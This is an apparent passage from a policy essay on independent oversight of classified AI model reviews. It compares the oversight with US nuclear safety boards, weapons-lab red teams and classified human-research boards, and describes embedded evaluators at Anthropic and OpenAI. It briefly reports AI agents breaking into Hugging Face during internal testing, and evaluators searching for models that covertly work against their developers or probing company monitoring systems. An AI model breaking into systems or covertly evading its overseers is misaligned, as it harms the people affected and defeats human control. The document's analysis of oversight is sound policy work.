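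Section 3 also called for a voluntary framework by the same deadline. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model.

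The tests measure only what a model can do to computers, and a safety reviewer needs to know more than that. A model's skill at this doesn't show whether it is well behaved or would give commanders terrible advice, so a finding that it falls below the threshold would be little help in deciding whether to use it for military planning. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

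The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to identify the risks. It found the resources for the benchmarking unclear too. But it expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and attack tests. If so, the government would gain some of the developers' evidence, even if it shared little of its own.

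Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used an export-control power it had never before used to control access to an AI model, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. The government first restored Mythos 5 only to partners it had approved, then lifted all the export controls on June 30. The directive did not rest on the voluntary framework, which did not yet exist, but a company deciding whether to volunteer would surely remember it.

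### How officials put the framework into effect

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, some of which had already commented on a draft. The companies could not scan or photograph the final document at the meeting and have essentially relied on memory since, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

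Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said it did not clearly define either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the strongest Chinese ones. Companies are to submit models that are as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies will review them.

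Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because further training could make earlier results out of date. But by then, the developer may have used the model internally for months. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working inside the company's own test environment, before any release. A review that starts 30 days before a model reaches its first partners would come too late to prevent an incident like that.

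The reported rules also call for high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses a model during the review, and limits on access by the developer's employees. The logs could help a later investigator. The limits on employees might reduce the risk of theft or an accident, but they could also exclude the people best able to explain a strange test result.

The table shows who can see the main parts of the system, as far as the order, press reports and court documents reveal.

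| Part of the system | Companies taking part | Outside researchers and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Whatever officials choose to share | Researchers may receive assessments "as appropriate"; the public sees nothing |
| Text of the framework | Shown at a meeting, with no scans or photographs | Withheld |
| Names of trusted partners | Sent to AI labs by email or letter | Withheld |
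| Legal authority | Not publicly known | Withheld |

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework, but not the classified benchmark or threshold, under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued four federal agencies on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that Trump's order makes only the benchmarking classified. A White House official had seemed to agree in August, telling reporters that the administration would not broadcast things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

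The two sides reached an agreement in September. But on October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarizes the government's letter and its list of 30 records, which total 60 pages. The framework, dated July 31, is seven pages long. A draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority, is also seven pages. The other 46 pages are messages to AI labs that identify trusted partners. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by November 6.

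The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information. In its letter, it warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", wording close to the definition of Top Secret. This response is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Somebody may have classified the document after the remark, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

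Even a list of withheld records can be useful. The earliest message about trusted partners is dated June 25, more than a month before the framework was complete, so officials had begun approving partners before they finished the rules for choosing them. A dated list of a program's test reports would similarly help a safety reviewer who could not read the reports.

### Reasons for secrecy

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. In a later letter, it gave several legal grounds besides national security: the names of partners come from confidential customer lists, a 2015 law protects cybersecurity information that companies share with the government, and other exemptions cover legal advice and internal deliberations.

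A Semafor columnist offers a more practical defense. He thinks the review's real value is that it lets the government learn early what new models can do in cyber attack and defense, knowledge it would want to keep private anyway. He also suspects that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe. He concedes that a secret approval process does not inspire confidence.

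There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If officials published them, the answers could end up in a model's training data, and hostile hackers could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers important. The names of trusted partners deserve some protection too, since a list of companies with early access to a powerful model would help anyone hoping to steal it.

The case for hiding the rest is much weaker. It is hard to see how an enemy could exploit the length of a review, the materials a developer must hand over or the procedure for challenging a mistake. Officials could also publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming the partners. If the seven pages mix such rules with real secrets, the government could black out the secrets. The government says in its letter that it cannot reasonably separate anything for release, and a judge could check that claim better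 than the public could.

Secrecy also hinders safety work outside the government. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organization, published an analysis based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy contrasts these publications with the framework, under which independent evaluators cannot find out whether the government tests for the same kind of failure. They may therefore duplicate its work or leave a gap they assume it has covered. Axios reports that the final framework has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before release.

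Companies that officials did not brief may also stay away from the review because they know too little about it, people in the industry told Semafor. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies in the process get details, which leaves other researchers and US allies guessing.

The critics want different things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the administration is creating a licensing regime in secret. Protect Democracy wants rigorous testing but does not trust this administration to act in good faith without scrutiny (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over so that outsiders can see and question its work. Publishing the rules would help with all three concerns, though it would not satisfy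 Thierer if the rules were burdensome.

### The NSA's several roles

Trump's order gives the NSA's director a leading role in setting the threshold and the final decision on whether a model crosses it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors while cleared officials keep the final decision.

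One body often both sets a standard and applies it, as a university does when it writes and marks its own exams. But a student can read the questions and dispute the mark, while a developer may see neither the NSA's questions nor its reasoning. If the benchmark has a mistake, such as a task the testers didn't realize was impossible, the agency might repeat the error with every model.

The NSA also uses these models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wants access to a wide range of them, and the agency is helping to implement the classified tests, according to Defense One (2026). An agency that breaks into foreign networks might value a model for the same abilities that make it dangerous. It could therefore play down a risk to keep using a model, or exaggerate a risk so that fewer rivals get the model. Nobody has shown that the NSA has done either, but outsiders would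 struggle to find out.

There is still a good case for involving the agency, because few other organizations have as many cleared experts who know how real attacks work, and a test written without them could miss the most serious dangers. The Energy Department is in a similar position when it tests models on nuclear secrets. The order requires consultation with other officials, but this is a limited check because none of them has to repeat the tests or agree with the result.

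### Clearances for cryptography research

The NSA may soon extend secrecy into the companies' own research. On December 6, 2026, Reuters reported that the agency was weighing restrictions on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. Two unnamed people described the proposals, according to the Reuters text carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Under these proposals, people in the AI industry might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see any significant code-breaking result first. The agency did not respond to Reuters, which could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

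The same people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, with Anthropic stopping in October and Google in November. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were also restricting customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

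Days earlier, the NSA and US technology companies had announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed. If a model finds a flaw like that, criminals could exploit it before anyone replaces the protocol, which is a strong argument for telling a few trusted people first. But the announcement also prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption, which they could not have done if the NSA had kept the discovery to itself.

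Clearances would make safety review harder inside the companies. An Anthropic or OpenAI researcher can now generally study the company's models without the government's permission. Under the proposed rules, a model might produce a sensitive proof during a routine test, and the researcher who ran the test might not be allowed to read it. This would resemble the "born secret" rule for nuclear information.

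Foreign staff would have the most trouble. One of Reuters's sources said some non-American cryptographers could find their own work classified and lose access to it. The companies employ experts from all over the world and would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to Americans. A safety team could then lose its best expert on a result solely because of citizenship.

The rules might also fail to keep the discoveries secret. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, and eventually failed. A delay could still be worthwhile if it gave banks and software companies time to replace a broken protocol, but one source said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American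 ones. Anthropic's pause had already lasted nearly two months.

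## Independent reviewers with access to secrets in other fields

Reviewers of classified AI mostly see what an agency or a company chooses to show them. Some older secret programs give outsiders more access. The US government lets people from outside each program review the safety of its nuclear weapons plants, its weapon designs and its classified research on human subjects. The board that inspects the weapons plants has a legal right to see almost anything it thinks it needs.

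### The board that inspects the weapons plants

During the Cold War, the U.S. government kept independent inspectors out of its nuclear weapons plants so that it could produce as many weapons as possible. Workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 after revelations of reckless operations at the plants.

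The board is in the executive branch but separate from the Energy Department, which owns the plants. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section requires them to come from civilian life. The board may hire up to 130 staff. GAO reports that it has inspectors and other technical staff at five of the ten sites it oversees.

Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*, the energy secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it "considers necessary" for its work. The secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. If the secretary refuses a written request, the refusal must also be in writing. Twice a year the board and the secretary must each report these refusals to the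 congressional defense committees, and the secretary must give reasons.

The second ground for refusal is a form of need-to-know that applies to individuals. The secretary could use it to keep an inspector away from a document unrelated to that inspector's job. It would be much harder to use it to keep the whole board away from a subject.

Under the U.S. Code, the board can also issue subpoenas, which courts can enforce, and require the secretary to send it reports, including classified ones. It has a right to any weapon information it needs to oversee the plants, though it does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves.

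The board's recommendations, however, are not binding. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject one, and the board can allow 45 more. If the secretary rejects it, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must send the reasons to Congress and publish whatever is unclassified. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the president decides instead. The board cannot close a plant, and the law forbids it to delay construction of a new one.

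A rejected recommendation can still have some effect. The department rejected one about its tritium plant at Savannah River, South Carolina, where a fire after an earthquake could expose workers to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The board could not order safety improvements there, but in 2023 it responded by requiring a yearly report on them.

### The 2018 order

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, replacing its rules for dealing with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The previous manual, from 2001, covered workers at the sites and every defense nuclear facility, according to a staff presentation by DNFSB (2018). The new order defined public health and safety as the health and safety of people outside the site boundaries. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Public comment on nuclear safety board's access to information*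 (2018) that this would prevent the board from making recommendations about workers' safety.

Some nuclear hazards, such as criticality accidents like the one at Y-12 in 1958, endanger workers more than anyone else. The board's staff calculated that the order could limit the board to 29 percent of the department's defense nuclear facilities. The board would have had no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico.

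The order also sharply limited the board's access to the contractors who run the plants. Energy Department officials defended the order at a public hearing that August, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuke Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at DOE Weapons Sites* (2018). They said it did "not hinder cooperation" with the board or prevent the board from giving independent advice. The board's Republican and Democratic members all disagreed. They wrote to the energy secretary, Rick Perry, and to four congressional committees, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update*.

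Congress sided with the board in December 2019. It changed the board's right of "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access" and applied that right to facilities in every hazard category. It also limited the grounds for refusal, created the twice-yearly reports and added worker health and safety to the board's mission.

The department replaced the order in June 2020, about two years after issuing it. That October, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that the order had been inconsistent even with the original law. In 2022, at Congress's direction, the board and the department signed a memorandum on how they would work together.

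These changes seem to have worked for several years. The board had no refusals to report for the first half of 2021 (Weapons Complex Monitor, *DOE Complying With DNFSB Info. Requests So Far in 2021*, 2021) or the first half of 2025 (DNFSB, 2025). The board had won partly because it could cite a law and argue its case in public. The Pentagon office that could not see the A-12's cost data had no comparable way to force access.

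### The dispute in 2026

The department then began withdrawing access again. DNFSB (2026) told Congress in January that the secretary had not formally refused anything but that responses were late. On January 28 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons plants, refused to let the board's staff back into a regular call about safety at its sites. The next day it stopped sending them reports from two managers at the Nevada site, where scientists conduct nuclear experiments too small to sustain a chain reaction. It later resumed the reports but blacked out material it considered outside the board's authority.

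On March 10 two senior officials told the department's field managers in a memorandum to withhold draft safety standards and internal deliberations. If a request might exceed the board's authority, the managers were to send it to headquarters and the department's lawyers before providing anything.

DNFSB (2026) objected in an April 29 letter to the energy secretary, arguing that Congress had already rejected several of these positions in response to the 2018 order. The officials had also cited the rule that keeps weapon safety out of the board's functions but omitted the next sentence, which gives the board access to weapon information it needs.

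The officials have a reasonable argument about the limits of the board's authority. The board oversees only defense nuclear facilities, and a large site has many other buildings. Its right to information covers what it needs for its own responsibilities, so someone has to decide where those responsibilities end. The board could gradually expand its own authority if it made that decision, but if the department made it, the organization under review would choose what its reviewer may examine. The words "as the Board considers necessary" favor the board, and GAO took the same view of the 2018 order.

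Blacking out parts of a report also relies on the person doing it knowing what matters. An official who removes everything about a neighboring building might unknowingly remove a fact as important as the boxes behind the wall at Oak Ridge.

The dispute has already stopped at least one safety review. Workers who assemble and take apart nuclear weapons at the Pantex Plant in Texas use electrical testers on them, and stray electricity from a faulty tester could be extremely dangerous. The board's staff asked for 33 documents about the testers and held two meetings with the people responsible. On March 11, the day after the memorandum, the NNSA paused its support while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject.

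DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress on July 10 that it could not carry out this review. It listed eight explicit refusals in six months and described its access problems as the most significant in its history. The NNSA had also stopped sending it weekly reports from Y-12. The department had not delivered its annual report on criticality safety, which covers the same kind of hazard that Segrè found at Y-12.

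In many other cases the department did not answer. The law requires a written notice when the secretary refuses a request, but it sets no deadline for a reply beyond the word "prompt". An official can therefore keep a document from the board without a formal refusal that the secretary would have to explain to Congress. The board now reports long silences as "constructive denials". This is a sensible practice for any reviewer with a right of access, because otherwise the official record could show no refusals while the reviewer sees very little.

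The board also has only one of its five seats filled, by Patricia Lee, so it lacks the quorum it needs to issue formal recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). This campaign website blames both recent Democratic and Republican administrations for the vacancies. Some department officials have cited the lack of a quorum as a reason for not responding to requests. The board replies that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members it has.

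The vacancies might also weaken the board's subpoena power. A subpoena must be signed by the chair or a member the chair has chosen, and Lee signed both the April letter and the July report only as a board member. The board has delegated some of the chair's powers, but the department could still challenge a subpoena over who signed it. Whatever their cause, the vacancies have taken away the board's main tool without any change in the law.

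The public also sees less, because the board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports while it works with the department on reviewing documents for sensitive information (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. Congress could intervene as it did in 2019, but the law already gives the board a very strong right to information. Filling the board's seats and questioning the secretary about the missing documents would probably help more than another amendment.

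### Reviews between the weapons laboratories

The weapons themselves get a different kind of review. Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear explosive parts of US weapons. A third, Sandia, designs most of the other parts, such as the electronics that arm and fire the weapons. Either Los Alamos or Livermore is responsible for the nuclear parts of each type of weapon, so the other has experts who know how such weapons work but did not design that one.

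Their criticism became more important after the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, because a test could no longer prove a confident designer wrong. In the 2015 study *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, described a nuclear test as in some sense the ultimate peer review.

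Every year the directors of the three laboratories assess whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether any problem requires a nuclear test. A 2002 law requires each director to set up a "red team" that includes experts from the other laboratories. The team examines the assessment, challenges it and gives its findings to the director. The director can disagree, but must summarize and discuss the findings in a report to the secretaries of energy and defense, who send it to the president. This makes it harder for a director to hide an objection, though the director still writes the summary.

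Scientists from one laboratory need more than a clearance to see another's data. The Energy Department divides its most sensitive weapon information into categories called Sigmas, which require separate authorization. Sigma 18, for example, covers complete weapon designs, and Sigma 15 covers the systems that prevent unauthorized use. An experienced Livermore designer would probably already have many of these authorizations, and an assignment to review a Los Alamos weapon gives the designer the need-to-know.

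Since about 2010 Los Alamos and Livermore have also made independent assessments of each other's weapons. The reviewing scientists can use their own laboratory's computer codes to repeat an important calculation and see whether they get the same answer. A reviewer who only reads the first laboratory's report could check its reasoning but might miss an error in the code. Someone reviewing an AI model has a similar advantage if they can run the model again rather than only read a transcript of its behavior.

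The National Academies broadly approved of the peer review of the nuclear explosive parts. They had more concerns about Sandia, where fewer outsiders can judge the work because no other laboratory designs the same components. They also worried that designers who only maintain old weapons would lose the skills needed to criticize a new design, and recommended competitions in which the laboratories would build prototypes.

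These reviewers are less independent than the Safety Board. The laboratories depend on the same agency for money and on the same old test data, so they could share a mistaken assumption. They compete for work, which gives each a reason to look for faults in the other's designs, but a reviewer may go easy on colleagues who will review her own weapon next year. There seems to be no well-documented public case of one laboratory refusing data to another's red team. That might mean access works well, but a dispute over weapon designs would probably stay secret.

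### Classified research on human subjects

In January 1994 President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments after newspapers reported that doctors had injected people with plutonium. In its final report, in October 1995, the committee found that the government had sponsored several thousand radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to cause harm. But between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, generally without their informed consent. The first was a construction worker at Oak Ridge.

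Secrecy had protected officials as well as national security. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Manhattan Project's successor, told staff to keep documents on human experiments secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Today's classification order forbids secrecy meant only to avoid embarrassment.

The committee recommended that researchers always obtain informed consent for classified experiments. It also wanted an independent panel of nongovernmental experts and citizens with security clearances to review these experiments.

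Most federally funded research on people goes through an institutional review board, a committee that checks the risks and the consent process. The institution doing the research usually appoints it. Unlike the Safety Board, this committee can stop work. The institution's managers cannot approve a study the committee has rejected, and the committee can suspend a study that breaks the rules or unexpectedly causes serious harm.

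Clinton's memorandum of March 27, 1997, *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*, built on these boards instead of creating the independent panel. It directed agencies to propose new rules for classified studies:

- Researchers could not waive informed consent. They would have to tell subjects that the study was classified and, with a narrow exception, which agency was sponsoring it.
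- The review board would have to include a cleared member from outside the government.
- A board member who objected to an approval could appeal to the head of the agency, and then to the president's science adviser. The adviser could decide the case or convene a new board of cleared outsiders.
- Agencies would have to disclose each year how many classified studies they had and how many people took part.

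The appeal would have given a lone dissenter a way to contest a decision without leaking secrets. If four members of a five-person board approved a secret drug trial but the outside member thought the subjects didn't understand the risk, the majority's decision would ordinarily stand. Clinton's plan would have let the outside member take the objection beyond the agency that wanted the trial.

The agencies carried out only part of this plan. They never put the changes into the Common Rule, the shared regulation that governs human research at most federal agencies, even when they revised it in 2017. The Energy Department and the Pentagon adopted many of the protections in their own rules, and the Energy Department has a central board for classified studies. But an agency can change its own rules more easily than a regulation it shares with others.

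The 2017 revision also does not cover "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence, defense and other national security missions. Each agency decides which activities qualify, so it could avoid the review boards by treating a project as an operation, perhaps in good faith. There seems to be no public record of anyone using the appeal that Clinton described, so it is hard to know whether it would have protected anybody.

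### How the arrangements compare

| | Safety Board | Laboratory red teams | Boards for classified human research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | The president, with Senate confirmation | The director of the laboratory under review | Usually the institution or agency doing the research |
| Access | A legal right to what the board considers necessary | Authorization for the weapon data under review | The study plan and consent documents, for cleared members |
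| Expertise | Its own engineers and inspectors | Scientists who design similar weapons | A mixture of scientists and others |
| Power to stop work | None | None | Can reject or suspend a study |

The Safety Board has the strongest legal right to information, but its trouble using that right has also been the most public. The red teams appear to have less trouble, perhaps because their members already work inside the weapons program and give their criticism to the director privately. An agency may find it easier to share secrets with people who are unlikely to embarrass it. That would be a reason to use such reviewers for technical questions, but not to rely on them alone.

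The human research boards can stop a study without first persuading a cabinet secretary. But they depend heavily on what researchers tell them, and approving a misleading plan protects no one. They also lose their power over an activity if an agency decides it is not research. An AI safety reviewer could lose authority the same way if a program described its first trial of a model as an operation.

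AI reviewers would also have fewer settled standards. An inspector at Y-12 can compare the uranium in a tank with a limit based on well-understood physics. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the science of evaluating AI models as still in its early stages, and in 2025 companies had not even agreed on when to test them. OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time a model's effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If effective computing power grew eightfold, OpenAI's rule would require three rounds of tests and each of the others only one. A reviewer with full access could show that a company had broken its own rule, but would struggle to show that the rule was unsafe.

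AI models also change much faster than what these other reviewers examine. A yearly assessment makes sense for a weapon that stays in service for decades. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that serious risks could arise before training ends.

The Safety Board's procedure would be far too slow for classified AI programs. The secretary gets 30 days to comment on a draft recommendation, 45 to respond to the final version, 30 to reconsider after a rejection and 90 to write a plan, followed by a year to carry it out. That adds up to 560 days, not counting extensions or the board's own work. The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic's models in 2026 was scheduled to take less time.

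## Designing safety staff with access across compartments

Reviewers of classified AI would have to work faster than the nuclear Safety Board does and compare evidence from more organizations. Several recent proposals would create staff positions for this job, and in late 2026 two AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. The designs differ mainly in how much a reviewer may see and who can revoke that access.

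### What the proposals would let reviewers see

Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed plan, which is for a hypothetical government AGI project. An act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or reject major steps, such as training a model with a new level of computing power. The board would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors.

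Giving board members the same access as contractors is a vague standard, because contractors in a divided project have different access. One might have access to the training code and another only to the cooling system. A board member with the same access as either one could not compare the training data with the test results. Congress would have to give the board the combined access of all the contractors or list the subjects it may examine.

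The plan also includes an internal audit team to check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether the rules worked. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a special inspector general could do this. Congress has created such offices for particular programs, including the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue after the 2008 financial crisis. Inspectors general can issue subpoenas, but she thinks ordinary inspector general's offices and GAO probably lack the technical expertise. The special office would also need a stronger right of access than the Pentagon's inspector general, whose audits the secretary of defense can stop.

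A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of a model's development. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it kept separate from the people who decide which risks to accept, because those people's hopes for the project could distort the estimate. She cites a 1983 National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, that called for a clear distinction between assessing risks and managing them. The report did not recommend separate staff, because they might communicate less. She accepts the separation and suggests weekly meetings to make up for it. In a compartmented project, though, everyone at those meetings would need access to everything discussed.

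Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists covers only the government's classified cyber tests. The Pentagon would choose the assessors from federally funded research centers, which do long-term technical work for the government. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, so they could start sooner than a new agency.

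The centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, and Liu argues that this makes them independent of the companies whose models they would assess. But a center that depends on Pentagon contracts might hesitate to tell the department that a model it favors is unsafe. The assessors would also need separate permission to learn how a military unit planned to use the model.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan from November, would place independent examiners inside AI companies. It is modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and also cites the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations Pentagon staff in weapons contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. Government agencies would first publish a scale of AI hazards with the safeguards required at each level, giving examiners a standard to check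 against. An examiner at a company could see how it trained and tested a model. Once the Pentagon installed the model on a classified network, she could keep examining it only if she also had a clearance and a need-to-know there.

Harris and Harris (2025) consider the problem from a security perspective in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project could work. They describe the leading American AI labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers in them. They worry particularly about people inside the labs, because the party puts pressure on those with family or financial ties to mainland China. The claim rests partly on unnamed insiders and partly on known spying cases, which are better evidence that the threat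 is real than of how many labs have spies.

Yet Harris and Harris also want strong oversight, with checks like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can control the technology. They warn that a project cannot add security late because secure facilities take years to build. The same applies to reviewers. If a project draws up its access lists before anyone thinks about safety review, every reviewer will have to ask for an exception.

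### METR inside Anthropic

The closest working example comes from a commercial company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company gave six METR staff equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) says their use of internal tools and systems is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

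Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. A classified program would make a similar bargain, but it would have military secrets to protect as well as commercial ones.

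METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

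Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but reviewers with deeper access might well see more that they cannot publish. A classified program could partly solve this by giving the complete report to cleared officials who do not run the program.

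Even these terms are much better than some METR accepted a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote.

There is good reason to embed safety evaluators. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It adds that safety depends on a company's procedures as well as the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses that nobody could have found by questioning the finished model.

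### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organizations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different part of the company to examine:

- Apollo Research has six people for four months. They will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and for anything in training that rewards it.
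- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work.
- Goodfire will study model internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

This division of labor is sensible, but it splits the evidence between reviewers. A training record might look harmless to METR and an odd pattern in the model's internals might look harmless to Goodfire, even though the two together would alarm anyone who saw both. Catching the problem would require someone who is allowed to compare them.

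Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each team member, checking for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

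OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish any results about unreleased models. The second restriction is a significant drawback if Apollo Research is right that severe risks can arise before a model is released. But the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. A classified program could copy this by sending the full findings to a congressional committee.

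Transluce will also publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This amounts to an *access record*, a reviewer's written list of what she requested and saw, and what the program refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its limits in public as essential.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo Research's interviews with OpenAI employees. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives management the first chance to answer an employee's complaint, so a worried engineer might keep quiet.

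Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the four agreements but says they do not meet that promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A secret program may still be more likely to adopt OpenAI's narrower terms, because a manager could approve them without giving anyone a view of the whole program.

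### Right, request and the time it takes

The evaluators at both companies have access because the companies agreed to it. This dependence on company consent is a weakness that Britain shares. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British AI regulation.

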